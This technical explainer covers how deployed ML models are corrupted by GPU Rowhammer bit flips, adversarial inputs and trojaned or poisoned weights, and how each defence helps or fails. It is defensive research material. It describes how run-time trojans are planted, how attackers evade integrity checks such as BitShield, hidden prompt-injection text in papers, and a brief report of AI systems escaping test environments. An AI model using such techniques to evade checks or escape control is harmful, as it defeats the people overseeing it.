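The chance that at least one of these places holds part of the classifier is about 1%, unless the attacker can steer it there. This estimate is very rough because the figure of 12 comes from a single silent corruption.

The hospital should also consider how many neighbours it has. If n programs share the GPU, and each of the others has an independent probability p of being hostile or under an attacker's control, the chance of at least one dangerous neighbour is

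$$P = 1-(1-p)^{\,n-1}$$

If p were 1%, the chance would be about 3% with four shares, 7% with eight and 9% with the ten that the forum administrator chose. Nobody knows the true value of p, but the chance rises with the number of shares. Neighbours also change over time, and each new one adds to the risk. Even an honest customer's account could be a threat, because an attacker could have stolen it.

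Some wrong answers would harm patients more than others. Staff would notice within an hour if a classifier called every X-ray abnormal, but they could take longer to notice if it called every X-ray normal, because many of the images really are normal. In the DeepHammer attack, Yao and colleagues could choose which class their damaged classifier assigned to almost every image, so an attacker with the same knowledge and precision might be able to choose "normal".

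The most likely problem after the move, however, is an accident. AWS warns that one program on a time-sliced GPU can use up memory that others need, and NVIDIA states that time-slicing provides no fault isolation. A neighbour's badly written program could take the classifier offline. The hospital would then get no answers, which is an availability problem, but its staff would know.

If the hospital can see the contractor's Kubernetes settings, it can check whether it has a whole GPU. NVIDIA's software normally labels a time-sliced GPU by adding "SHARED" to the GPU's name or "shared" to the end of the resource's name. If the hospital buys only a finished X-ray service, it sees neither name and depends on what the contractor tells it.

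### How realistic are the hardware attacks?

Rowhammer researchers argue that the obstacles to an attack are falling quickly. GPUThor (2026) flipped bits on the A6000 at about 7,000 times the rate of GPUHammer (2025), and ECC is no longer a complete defence. Many companies also run public models, so an attacker doesn't need to steal the weights. According to TNW, the GPUThor researchers advise against sharing a physical GPU between tenants who don't trust each other.

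The first reason for doubt is that there are no known victims. In 2025, TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported that nobody was actively exploiting the weakness. Sims later wrote that no Rowhammer attack was known outside the laboratory, although researchers had studied the fault for more than a decade.

There are also practical reasons for doubt. Large language models commonly run on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, where neither GPUHammer nor GPUThor produced a bit flip. Providers often dedicate whole GPUs to these models, and the largest models need several. Even on a vulnerable card, the attacker has to get onto the same GPU as the chosen victim, and the experiments that defeated ECC assumed the attacker was alone on the card.

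Some attacks may have gone unreported because operators didn't recognize them. With ECC off, the GPU doesn't record a flipped bit, and restarting the service usually removes it. An operator whose classifier suddenly failed and then recovered after a restart would probably blame a software bug. But unrecognized attacks can't fully explain a decade without a reported case, since criminals who profit from a technique tend to use it often enough for someone to notice.

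A better explanation may be that attackers have easier options. TNW mentions two AI systems that escaped from test environments in summer 2026, Kimi K3 in a test at the UK's AI Security Institute and a group of OpenAI's agents. Neither needed a hardware flaw. The bugs Wiz discovered in NVIDIA's container and server software also support this explanation, because an attacker who can take over a server through a bug has no reason to spend days looking for weak memory cells.

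Attacks through inputs, by contrast, have already been used outside the laboratory. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions for AI systems to review them favourably. The papers' authors worked at 14 universities and other institutions. This attack on integrity required only white or very small print. It also required little knowledge of the target, since the authors could not have known which model, if any, a reviewer would use.

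In 2024, the security company JFrog reported finding about a hundred malicious model files on Hugging Face, including one that gave an outsider control of the computer that loaded it. Some of these files may have been researchers' tests. The danger JFrog described came from programs hidden in the files, not from trojans in the weights. Attackers seem to have used model hubs mainly to deliver ordinary malware, perhaps because malware gives them control of the whole machine, while a trojan only makes the model give wrong answers.

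By the same reasoning, criminals might first use Rowhammer on GPUs to take control of the host rather than to corrupt a model. Wrong answers from someone else's classifier are hard to turn into money, except in special cases such as insurance fraud. Control of the host, which the 2026 attacks on page tables provide, lets an attacker steal data from everyone on it or demand a ransom. For a small model on a shared workstation card, the researchers' warnings deserve more weight than the lack of recorded attacks, because each of the main preconditions can be met there when ECC is off. The operator of a large language model on its own data-centre GPUs has much more reason to worry about hostile text in the web pages the model reads than about Rowhammer.

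## Which protections prevent which attack?

Each protection does nothing against at least one of the three attacks. A company can protect the memory that holds the parameters θ, choose parameters that tolerate changes, guard against hostile inputs x, or check where θ came from. Most of these measures cost money, slow inference or reduce accuracy.

### Separate hardware

Renting a whole GPU is the surest protection against bit flips caused by another customer. If the road-sign company does this, no other customer can hammer the memory rows next to its weights. But if its classifier needs only a quarter of a GPU and the provider charges in proportion, a whole one costs four times as much and leaves three quarters of the hardware idle. On cards that support it, a MIG partition costs less and still keeps tenants in separate memory banks.

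Neither option protects the host's main memory or stops a malicious package that the company itself installs. Adversarial inputs and trojaned models work as before, except that a neighbour can no longer steal the weights from GPU memory to craft better inputs.

Software might separate tenants on cards without MIG. For main memory, researchers have designed operating systems that keep each tenant's data in its own region, sometimes with unused guard rows between regions. Lin and colleagues think such methods could extend to GPUs if the driver supported them. A driver could also change the memory layout on every run, or wait before reusing freed memory, making it harder to steer a victim's weights onto a weak cell. These changes would slow an attacker but not rule out an attack, and they could make legitimate programs slower or increase their memory use.

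### ECC and the IOMMU

ECC stopped all the GPU attacks that came before GPUThor. On a 48 GB card like the A6000, it takes up 3 GB of memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%.

A stronger code could correct more flips per block. Lin and colleagues suggest Chipkill, a type of code that keeps servers working when an entire memory chip fails. They warn that it could take noticeably more storage and bandwidth than the present code, and call for research into codes that need less of both.

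NVIDIA published new advice on 21 August 2026, according to TNW. In OSG's summary, the company still recommends ECC but now also recommends turning on the IOMMU, using data-centre products where security matters more, monitoring for memory errors, and reviewing who shares each GPU. OSG adds that operators should not rely on ECC alone for complete protection, and that updating the driver does not fully solve the problem.

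The IOMMU mainly protects the host rather than the model. It can stop an attacker who has corrupted a GPU page table from taking control of the whole machine, but it does not restrict access to the GPU's own memory. The attacker can therefore change the road-sign classifier's weights even when the IOMMU is on.

### Refreshing rows before they fail

ECC repairs bits after they flip. Refreshing a threatened row in time prevents the flip by restoring the row's charge, but it is difficult to know which rows need refreshing.

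Most current memory has a built-in defence called target row refresh (TRR), which tracks heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours. According to *Loaded Dice* (2026), a study of Rowhammer defences, the tracker typically holds 4 to 28 rows per bank. A bank has thousands of rows, so an attacker can overload the tracker with decoy rows.

Refresh management (RFM) also counts how often programs activate rows anywhere in a bank. *Not so Refreshing* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, which has two thresholds. At the lower one, the memory controller can order the chip to refresh rows that seem at risk. If the controller delays and the count reaches the upper threshold, the bank accepts no more accesses until a refresh lowers the count. An attacker cannot avoid this limit with decoys, because they raise the count too. However, the chip still has to work out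 which rows to refresh.

Per-row activation counting (PRAC) removes that guesswork by giving every row its own counter. The industry body JEDEC added it to the DDR5 standard in April 2024 (*ARTA*, 2026). When a row's count gets too high, the chip alerts the memory controller, which has up to 180 nanoseconds before it must give the chip time to refresh the neighbouring rows.

A protection defined in a standard works only if products use it. *McSee* (Jattke, Marazzi and colleagues, 2025) recorded the signals between processors and DDR5 memory and found that neither Intel nor AMD processors sent any RFM commands, although a third of the DDR5 devices tested needed them for proper protection. Intel's memory controllers used a different defence, activating some rows themselves to restore their charge.

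DDR5 has nevertheless been harder to attack than DDR4. In *Phoenix*, Meyer, Jattke and colleagues (2026) attribute this to better TRR inside the chips, which leaves far fewer gaps for an attacker to exploit. They still built attacks that use the remaining gaps, but these attacks must stay synchronized with thousands of refreshes.

Some GPUs seem to use RFM. Nazaraliyev and colleagues measured memory delays on four GeForce cards (RTX 3070 Ti, 3080 and 4060 models) and found the pauses they expected from RFM. This is an inference from timing, but it fits with GPUThor causing no bit flips on cards with GDDR6X, a faster variant of GDDR6. Lin and colleagues name RFM as a possible reason for that result, and list both RFM and PRAC as defences that would work against GPUThor.

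Refresh management creates new problems for tenants who share a bank, because one tenant's accesses affect another's delays. On the GeForce cards, Nazaraliyev and colleagues used these delays to send more than 50 kilobytes per second between two programs that were not supposed to communicate. They could also identify which application a neighbour was running, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false identifications) of up to 95%. They made other programs run 4.8 times slower on average by triggering the upper threshold. *Understanding and Mitigating Covert Channel and Side Channel Vulnerabilities Introduced by RowHammer* (2025) reports that PRAC also leaks information through timing. An operator with this protection therefore gives up some confidentiality and availability for better integrity. That is probably a good trade for a road-sign classifier, since a neighbour learns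 little of value from knowing that it is running.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing uses hardware to keep a customer's data secret even from the cloud provider. Some processors do this by encrypting the customer's part of main memory, and they let the customer check remotely what software is running.

On NVIDIA GPUs, this mode prevents attacks like GPUHammer by giving the whole card to one virtual machine, not through encryption.

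Encrypting memory keeps it secret but does not keep it intact. Suppose a server encrypts its weights in blocks of 16 bytes, a common block size, and an attacker flips one bit of the encrypted data. When the server decrypts the block, all 16 bytes come out as random values. If the block held eight 16-bit floating-point weights, each now has a one-in-two chance of having its top exponent bit set, which makes it far too large. The chance that at least one of them does is

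$$1-\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{8} \approx 99.6\%$$

Without encryption, flipping one random bit of a 16-bit weight sets its top exponent bit only about 1 time in 16. Encryption by itself could therefore make indiscriminate damage easier, but it could also make a run-time trojan almost impossible, because the attacker cannot choose the new values.

To protect integrity, the hardware must also store a cryptographic checksum for each block and reject data that does not match. Intel's SGX, an older system for ordinary processors, includes such a check on data outside the chip. Yao and colleagues considered it as a defence against DeepHammer but noted that it slows large models considerably. For GPUs, Lin and colleagues recommend integrity-checked memory as a future defence against GPUThor. Their experiments do not establish whether NVIDIA's confidential mode would detect a changed bit in GPU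 memory. A company that chooses this mode can rely on secrecy and exclusive use of the card, but should ask the vendor for evidence that it protects integrity before relying on it for that.

An insider with physical access to the machine may also defeat the secrecy. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* describes TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers put a device between a processor and its DDR5 memory and extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing systems. A tenant who only runs programs on the machine cannot do this.

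### Limiting what a changed parameter can do

If an attacker does manage to flip a bit, the model's design affects how much harm follows. Hong and colleagues tried to contain the damage in floating-point models by capping the values that pass from one layer to the next:

$$\operatorname{ReLU}_A(z) = \min\big(\max(0,z),\,A\big)$$

The ordinary ReLU function has no upper limit. A common variant, ReLU6, caps the output at 6. The researchers replaced ReLU with ReLU6 in two trained photograph classifiers, and also tried capping the output in each layer at the largest value seen on a set of test images. They then repeated their single-flip test on 20,000 parameters of each model.

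| Model | Cap | Accuracy | Vulnerable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | none | 56.5% | 47.3% |
| AlexNet | 6 | 39.8% | 2.8% |
| AlexNet | largest value seen | 56.5% | 5.3% |
| VGG16 | none | 64.3% | 41.1% |
| VGG16 | 6 | 38.6% | 11.7% |
| VGG16 | largest value seen | 64.3% | 12.1% |

A cap of 6 ruins the accuracy of a model that was not trained with it. The adaptive cap protects almost as well, with no measured loss of accuracy, partly because no value from the images used to set the cap can exceed it. Unusual but legitimate photographs might produce values above the cap. For a small digit classifier trained with ReLU6 from the start, the vulnerable share fell from 50.2% to 1.4% with no loss of accuracy.

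Capping helps most against an attacker who flips bits at random. The adaptive cap makes a random flip about nine times less likely to damage AlexNet. But 5.3% of AlexNet's 61 million parameters, more than three million, remain vulnerable, and an attacker who can choose which bit to flip needs only one of them. The cap also does not cover the last layer, which turns its values directly into the model's answer. OneFlip plants its trojan there by doubling a weight rather than making it enormous.

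Quantisation limits how much an attack can change a parameter's value. Hong and colleagues also tested binarisation, which allows only the values −1 and 1 in every layer except the first. Their digit classifier was 99.2% accurate with floating-point weights, 99.0% with 8-bit weights and 98.4% when binarised. The share of vulnerable parameters fell from 49% with floating-point weights to zero with 8-bit weights and 1% when binarised (the paper's introduction gives an approximate 1–2% for both). Most of the vulnerable parameters in the binarised model were in its first and last layers.

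These results cover only single bit flips. DeepHammer ruined 8-bit models with only 2 to 24 chosen flips, and CoarseHammer required no knowledge of their weights, so quantisation alone is not enough protection. It still helps, because the attacker must either make several flips or target a small part of the model.

Yao and colleagues looked for ways to strengthen quantised models further with little extra computation. Doubling the width of every layer in ResNet-20 helped a little. The ordinary version fell to 10.9% accuracy after 21 bit flips, while the wider one was still at 14.2% after 30. But doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights, so it adds a lot of computation and only slightly delays the attack.

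They also tested whether guarding the most dangerous bits would be enough. They searched VGG-16 for a damaging set of flips, excluded those bits, and searched again. After ten rounds, the attack was still about as effective as at the start, because the model had many other bits that would do nearly as much damage if flipped. A defence that guards a short list of weights is therefore unlikely to stop a search like DeepHammer's.

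Protecting whole layers may work better. The damaging bits cluster in the first and last few layers, so Yao and colleagues propose, but did not build, a defence that keeps those layers in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory on the chip, where bit flips in DRAM would not affect them. Some Intel processors let an administrator reserve cache space for one program. The defence would suit a classifier on an ordinary processor better than a large language model, whose layers are much bigger than the cache.

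None of these changes protects against the other two attacks. A quantised or capped model can still produce wrong outputs on adversarial inputs or carry a trojan from its publisher. These changes also help little once an attacker controls the GPU's page tables, because the attacker can then rewrite as many weights as necessary or change the program instead.

### Training against adversarial inputs

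Adversarial training is the main defence for image classifiers. At each step, the developer attacks the current model and then trains it on the results:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,t\big)$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the most harmful small change δ to an image. The outer part adjusts the parameters so that even the changed image gets the right label. If the developer uses ten gradient steps to find each δ, every training step takes about eleven passes through the network and back instead of one, so training needs roughly eleven times as much computation. Answering a request takes the same amount of computation as before.

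In the results that Bunzel collected, adversarially trained ImageNet models averaged 46.7% accuracy under attack, where an undefended model can score zero, but they lost 8.5 percentage points on unaltered images. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. Suppose a share p of requests are attacks, and a wrong answer to an attack does c times as much harm as an ordinary error. If an undefended model fails on every attack, the defence breaks even when

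$$8.5\,(1-p) = 46.7\,c\,p$$

If all errors are equally harmful, more than 15% of requests would have to be attacks before the defence prevented more harm than it caused. If only one request in 1,000 is an attack, each successful one would have to do about 180 times as much harm as an ordinary error. That may be true of a stop sign deliberately disguised as a speed limit sign, but it is unlikely for a service that sorts holiday photographs. The calculation overstates the defence's benefit, because it assumes that attackers keep their changes below ε.

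Adversarial training does nothing for parameters in memory, and a developer can train a model this way and still plant a trojan in it.

### Filtering and limiting inputs

An input filter examines each request before it reaches the model and rejects or cleans anything suspicious. For text, the filter may be a second model that looks for hidden instructions. For images, it may blur or compress the picture to try to destroy a fine adversarial pattern.

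Filters work best against attacks their developers have seen. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 defences for language models, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Filters can also reject honest requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of honest requests. Out of 10,000 requests, it will flag about 100 honest ones and, on average, 0.9 attacks, so staff who review the flagged requests would soon stop expecting to find attacks.

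Query limits are simpler, and their effects are more predictable. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day per account, the median attack by Ilyas and colleagues would have taken 12 days against a service that returned all its scores, and more than seven years against one that returned only the top label. But an attacker can open many accounts or craft the input on a substitute model. Papernot and colleagues trained a useful substitute with only 800 queries. Query limits also do nothing when the model is public, because the attacker already has the weights.

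The company can restrict what a language model with access to tools is able to do. If the recruiter's service has no permission to delete files or send messages, an instruction hidden in a job application cannot make it do either, although the instruction may still make it rank the applicant first.

A filter might also stop a trojan by removing its trigger. For example, blurring a photograph might erase a pattern of a few pixels. But the company normally does not know what the trigger looks like, and slight blurring would not remove a trigger such as a yellow square on a stop sign.

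### Signed models and records of origin

A digital signature protects a model file on its way from the publisher to the company. The publisher computes a hash, a short string of digits that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file, and signs it with a secret key. The company computes the hash of the file it received and uses the publisher's public key to check it against the signature. This takes almost no time and doesn't affect the model's accuracy.

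If the signature check succeeds, the company knows who published the file and that nobody has altered it since. The check stops an attacker who uploads a trojaned copy of a well-known model under a similar name, provided the company knows which key to expect. It does not show that the publisher's own model is clean, because a contractor who trojans the road-sign classifier can sign it with their own key and the check will still succeed.

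A signature also covers only one exact file. Quantising a signed model or converting it to another format produces a new file with a different hash, and the company then has to trust whoever made the change. Adapters need their own signatures for the same reason.

A record of provenance fills some of these gaps by listing the base model, the training data, the people who changed the model and the tools they used, ideally with a signature for each step. The company can use it to see whom it is trusting, and investigators can use it to trace other affected models if a trojan is discovered. But the record is only as reliable as the people who write it. It also would not have exposed the 250 poisoned documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, since an accurate list of billions of web pages would have included them. The company still needs to scan for trojans in any model from a publisher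 it does not fully trust, and scans find some kinds of trojan much better than others.

Signatures offer little protection against bit flips, because the server checks the model file and not the weights it is using. The exception is a flip in the operating system's file cache, where Tol and colleagues planted their trojans. A server that verifies the signature each time it loads the model would detect the altered copy. It would also catch an insider who swaps the model file, unless the insider holds the signing key or can switch off the check.

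### Combining the measures

The table shows what each measure does against the three attacks. The column for bit flips includes run-time trojans.

| Measure | Bit flips in a running model | Adversarial inputs | Trojaned model from a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole GPU or MIG partition | keeps neighbours' data out of the same GPU memory banks | makes weights harder to steal | no protection |
| ECC | corrects isolated flips, but GPUThor can get past it | makes weights harder to steal | no protection |
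| refresh management | prevents many flips where the hardware uses it | no protection | no protection |
| confidential computing on a GPU | removes neighbours; integrity check unproven | makes weights harder to steal | no protection |
| capped activations | fewer single flips do damage | no protection | no protection |
| quantisation | attacker needs several flips or a precise target | no protection | no protection |
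| adversarial training | no protection | fewer small changes succeed | no protection |
| filters and query limits | no protection | stop known attacks and raise costs | only if they remove the trigger |
| signed model | catches altered files when the server loads them | no protection | stops altered copies, but not a dishonest publisher |

For a time-sliced service, the most important decision is who shares the GPU. If all the programs belong to one company, time-slicing adds little risk unless an attacker takes over one of them. A company that would be sharing with strangers should prefer a MIG partition or a whole GPU, because no other measure in the table keeps a hostile program away from the company's memory.

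A company that has to share a time-sliced card with strangers should ask for a GPU model on which the published attacks found no flips, with ECC and the IOMMU turned on. It should run an 8-bit quantised version of its own model and verify the file's signature at every load. Together these measures cost much less than a whole GPU, and ECC and quantisation reinforce each other. When GPUThor silently gets past ECC, the hardware's false correction changes a bit that the attacker did not choose. This makes precise attacks harder, and quantised models tolerate imprecise ones well.

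The effect on the hospital's X-ray classifier can be roughly estimated. An A6000 with ECC on might have 96 places where silent corruption is possible, judging by the single case that Lin and colleagues observed. An 8-bit version of the classifier takes up 23 MB of the card's 48 GB. If each corruption changes four bits, and a single changed bit does no visible harm 99% of the time, the expected number of harmful places in the classifier's memory is

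$$96 \times \frac{23}{48{,}000} \times \big(1-0.99^{4}\big) \approx 0.002$$

The corresponding figure for the 16-bit version was about 0.01. The estimate assumes that the attacker cannot place the classifier on a weak memory cell, and it excludes attacks on page tables, where the number format makes no difference.

The company can defend against adversarial inputs at almost no expense by returning labels without scores and limiting queries. It should use adversarial training only if a successful attack would do far more harm than an ordinary mistake. The hospital might decide against it, since few people can alter an X-ray before the classifier receives it, and the training would make the classifier less accurate, causing it to miss pneumonia in X-rays that nobody has altered.

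## How can a corrupted service be noticed and its cause identified?

A service with a corrupted model usually keeps answering on time and reports no error, so someone has to look for the damage. The company running the service can inspect the weights, the program and the answers, while a customer can inspect only the answers.

### Comparing weights with a trusted checksum

A checksum is a short number computed from a large block of data, and it almost always changes when the data does. The company computes one from a model file it trusts and stores the result. While the service runs, the server regularly recomputes the checksum from the weights in memory and reloads the model if the two numbers differ.

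Most of the cost is the time it takes to read the memory. A language model with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes up 14 GB, which a GPU that reads 1 TB per second can go through in 14 milliseconds. If the check takes c seconds, the server repeats it every T seconds and r requests arrive per second, then

$$\text{share of time} = \frac{c}{T}, \qquad \text{answers before detection} \approx \frac{rT}{2}$$

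The second formula holds because a flip can occur at any moment between two checks, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval. At 100 requests per second, the model above gives these figures:

| Time between checks | Share of time spent checking | Average number of answers before detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.0004% | 180,000 |
| 1 minute | 0.02% | 3,000 |
| 10 seconds | 0.14% | 500 |
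| 1 second | 1.4% | 50 |

A server that restarts once a week and never checks its weights would give about 30 million answers, on average, between a bit flip and the next restart. Checking the road-sign classifier's 46 MB of weights even once a second would take less than 0.01% of the time.

If the server's checksum is just the sum of all the weights, it won't detect an attack that raises one weight and lowers another by the same amount. A cryptographic hash doesn't have this weakness but takes more computation. Flipping a bit of the stored checksum would not hide an attack, because the stored and computed checksums would then differ and the server would raise an alarm.

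### RADAR

Periodic checks always leave a gap in which the service can use corrupted weights. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) tries to close this gap by checking weights each time the processor loads them for a computation. Such frequent checks require a checksum that takes very little computation, so the researchers designed one for the most damaging bit flips in 8-bit models, those in a weight's top bit.

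RADAR divides each layer's weights into groups, adds up the weights in each group, and keeps only two bits of the sum M:

$$S_A = \left\lfloor \frac{M}{256} \right\rfloor \bmod 2, \qquad S_B = \left\lfloor \frac{M}{128} \right\rfloor \bmod 2$$

Suppose a group's weights add up to 300, which gives S_A = 1 and S_B = 0. Flipping the top bit of a weight of 5 turns it into −123 and lowers the sum to 172, which gives S_A = 0 and S_B = 1. Any single flip in a top bit moves the sum by 128, so it always changes S_B. Two such flips in the same direction move the sum by 256 and change S_A.

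Two flips in opposite directions would cancel out. To prevent this, RADAR uses a secret key to decide which weights to add and which to subtract, and it forms each group from weights that are far apart in the layer. An attacker who doesn't know the key or the grouping can't reliably choose flips that cancel.

When a group of weights fails the check, RADAR sets the whole group to zero instead of waiting for a clean copy of the model. Most weights are already close to zero, so this does much less harm than one very large wrong weight.

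Li and colleagues simulated 100 attacks of ten flips each, chosen by a gradient search. On ResNet-18, RADAR detected about 9.6 of the ten flips on average. The attack lowered the model's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.18%, and zeroing the affected groups brought it back to 66.3% with groups of 128 weights or 60.7% with groups of 512. (The paper's abstract gives a recovery to above 69%, which its own results table does not support.)

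The missed flips were probably in lower bits. Of 1,000 flips that the search chose for ResNet-18, 87 were not in the top bit. A flip in the second-highest bit moves the sum by only 64, which changes S_B about half the time. If all 87 were in the second-highest bit, RADAR would miss about 4% of the flips, close to the observed rate. An attacker could flip only second-highest bits, but would then need about 30 flips instead of ten to do similar damage to ResNet-20. A third checksum bit would catch those flips too.

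In a simulation of a small eight-core processor, RADAR made ResNet-18 1.8% slower and ResNet-20 5.3% slower. The checksums for ResNet-18 took up 5.6 KB. RADAR keeps the checksums and the key in on-chip memory, which the researchers assumed the attacker cannot alter. They designed RADAR for 8-bit weights, so it would have to be extended to cover the high-precision biases that CoarseHammer attacks.

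### BitShield

The program that performs the check is also stored in memory, so an attacker can flip its bits. In *BitShield*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) showed that a single flip can make a compiled model skip a checksum comparison. Their defence protects both the weights and the code of compiled models.

Before each layer runs, BitShield computes a checksum of the program's code and deliberately crashes the program if the result is wrong. Because an attacker might disable these comparisons, BitShield also checks each answer. It measures how strongly the weights of the last layer would have to change to turn the answer into an even guess among all classes. For a healthy model, this measure g stays within a range that the company can record on the training data. BitShield widens the range slightly and raises an alarm if g falls outside it:

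$$G_{\min} - e\,(G_{\text{avg}} - G_{\min}) \;\le\; g \;\le\; G_{\max} + e\,(G_{\max} - G_{\text{avg}})$$

G_min, G_avg and G_max are the lowest, average and highest values on the training data, and e is 0.3 in the main tests. To protect this second check, BitShield scrambles some of the numbers the check needs and uses the code's checksum as the key to unscramble them. If an attacker has changed the code, the key is wrong, so the numbers come out wrong and g will probably fall outside the range. The attacker therefore can't get past the check by skipping one comparison.

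Chen and colleagues tested BitShield on ten compiled image classifiers running on an ordinary processor. They simulated the bit flips using published data on how many cells are weak in real DDR4 memory. Their attackers knew how the defence worked and tried to avoid it. An attack succeeded if it lowered accuracy by at least 3% without triggering an alarm or a crash.

| Attack | Success without BitShield | Success with BitShield |
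|---|---|---|
| flips in code, for the greatest damage | 100% | 0% |
| flips in code, for slight damage | 100% | 0% |
| flips in weights | 96.2% | 7.5% |

On average, BitShield stopped 97.51% of the attacks and made the classifiers 2.47% slower. It stopped 92.5% of the attacks that flipped bits only in weights, though on one classifier almost a quarter of those attacks succeeded. The slowdown reached 8.2% for a classifier with 1,000 classes. BitShield did not detect every attack it stopped, because in 47% of the attempts on code the attacker found no usable bits and never started.

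These tests provide little evidence about run-time trojans. OneFlip lowered accuracy by at most 0.16 percentage points, so it would not have counted as a successful attack in them. Nobody has shown whether BitShield's range check would detect OneFlip's trigger.

False alarms seem to be rare on ordinary images. With e at 0.3, neither of the two classifiers that Chen and colleagues checked raised a false alarm on its own test images, and at most 1.3% of images from unrelated collections set one off. Yan, Qiu and Zhang object in *ObfusBFA* that unusual or adversarial inputs could still cause false alarms. An attacker could use such inputs to trigger alarms on purpose, although this would also reveal that someone was attacking the service.

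### What weight checksums miss

A checksum of the weights does not cover the code that uses them, so it would not detect FrameFlip, which alters a shared mathematical library, or JITterFlip, which alters the software that directs the GPU. The company can and should checksum this code too, because an attacker needs to change only one suitable bit. Yan and colleagues reversed each of 154,554 conditional branches in such a library, one at a time. In 85 cases the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell, and in another 148 the program crashed or stopped responding.

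A weight checksum also can't reveal an adversarial input, or a trojan that was already in the file when the company computed the reference.

The instructions that accompany a request can also be wrong, even when all the model's weights are correct. Providers of language models usually add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, to every customer's request. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached users of the chatbot Grok. The provider, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

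### Memory-error counters

An NVIDIA GPU counts the flipped bits that ECC corrects. Lin and colleagues note that ordinary users' programs can read this count, so a tenant can monitor it without the provider's help.

The ECC error counter is most useful for detecting an attacker who is still looking for weak memory cells. If GPUThor flips as many bits on an A6000 with ECC on as with it off, the hardware corrects about 600 errors for every one it cannot correct. An operator who sees thousands of corrected errors in a day should move other customers off the card, whether the cause is an attack or failing memory. An attacker who already knows where the weak cells are would cause far fewer errors, and with ECC off the GPU records none.

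### Test queries with known answers

The company can regularly send its own service a set of queries to which it knows the answers. If a fault changes the answers to a share p of all queries, the chance that at least one of n test queries reveals it is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

For a 95% chance of detection, the company needs about 3/p queries when p is small:

| Fault | Share of answers affected | Queries needed |
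|---|---|---|
| ten-class model reduced to guessing | 90% | 2 |
| slight general damage | 1% | 299 |
| one wrong answer in 10,000 | 0.01% | about 30,000 |
| trojan whose trigger is in one request in a million | 0.0001% | about 3 million |

A few queries are therefore enough to reveal indiscriminate damage, but even a very large test can miss a trojan. The last row also assumes that the company keeps drawing new queries from real traffic. If it reuses a fixed set without the trigger, p is zero and repeating the test will never reveal the trojan.

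Comparing scores instead of labels makes the test more sensitive. OneFlip, for example, slightly changes the scores of ordinary photographs, usually without changing their labels, so a company that had stored the original scores could notice the difference. This works only if the trojan was added after the company recorded the scores, because the stored scores of a model that arrived with a trojan already include its effects.

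### Tests that customers can run

A customer of a language-model service may want to know whether it still runs the stated model. They usually can't check this by comparing answers word for word, because language models generate text partly at random. Even the underlying probabilities vary between identical requests, since they depend slightly on the hardware and on the other requests in the batch.

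If the model is public, the customer can compare the service with a trusted copy. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected 250 answers from each source, an average of ten for each of 25 prompts, with up to 50 tokens per answer. They measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both had the same token. If both sources run the same model, answers from different sources should be about as similar as answers from the same source.

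This test detected quantised or watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, for less than a dollar each. Eleven of the services gave answers that differed from those of the published weights.

Such a difference does not prove that the provider swapped the model, because *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found large differences between copies of the same model that ran on different inference software. For smaller models, the method's detection rate for quantisation was often no higher than its false-alarm rate. *DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative that needs one answer per prompt from the service and typically about 100 from a local copy of the model. It checks whether the service's answers rank among the local ones as they would if both came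 from the same model.

Customers can also test whether a service has changed since an earlier date, without a local copy of the model. Chauvin and colleagues used log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. They sent the letter "x" ten times before and ten times after a suspected change, asked for one token each time, and compared the averages. The test could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

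*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement with a method called B3IT, which looks for prompts where two tokens tie as the most likely first token. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but in a tie, tiny rounding differences decide which token it gives, so both appear across repeated requests. A small change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and then only one token appears.

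Each check uses five of these prompts, three times each, so it takes 15 queries with one-token answers. If a two-way tie is intact, all three answers to a prompt will still agree one time in four by chance. The chance that this happens for all five prompts is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^5 \approx 0.1\%$$

Finding suitable prompts took fewer than 1,500 queries on most commercial services. The researchers then monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One provider's public change log explained one of them. The provider had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

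None of these tests identifies the cause of a change. They use ordinary prompts, which will almost never contain a trojan's trigger, so they can detect a trojan only through its side effects on ordinary answers. Even that requires the customer to compare the model with a clean copy or with records from before the trojan. The tests might still miss a trojan created by flipping a few bits, since the researchers tried them on larger changes, such as fine-tuning.

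### Finding the cause

Suppose the mapping firm complains that the road-sign service labelled a stop sign as a speed limit. The company should first save the photograph, the answer, the memory-error counts and a copy of the weights in memory, because reloading the model would destroy the evidence.

The company then repeats the request, first in a batch with other requests as usual, and then alone. If the answer is wrong only when other requests share the batch, another customer's input may be affecting the answer. If the error never returns, the cause was probably a temporary hardware fault.

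Next, the company reloads the model from disk. It must make sure the operating system does not supply a cached copy, which an attacker may also have altered. If reloading fixes the error, the weights in memory were wrong. If only restarting all the software fixes it, the flipped bits were probably in a library or another program.

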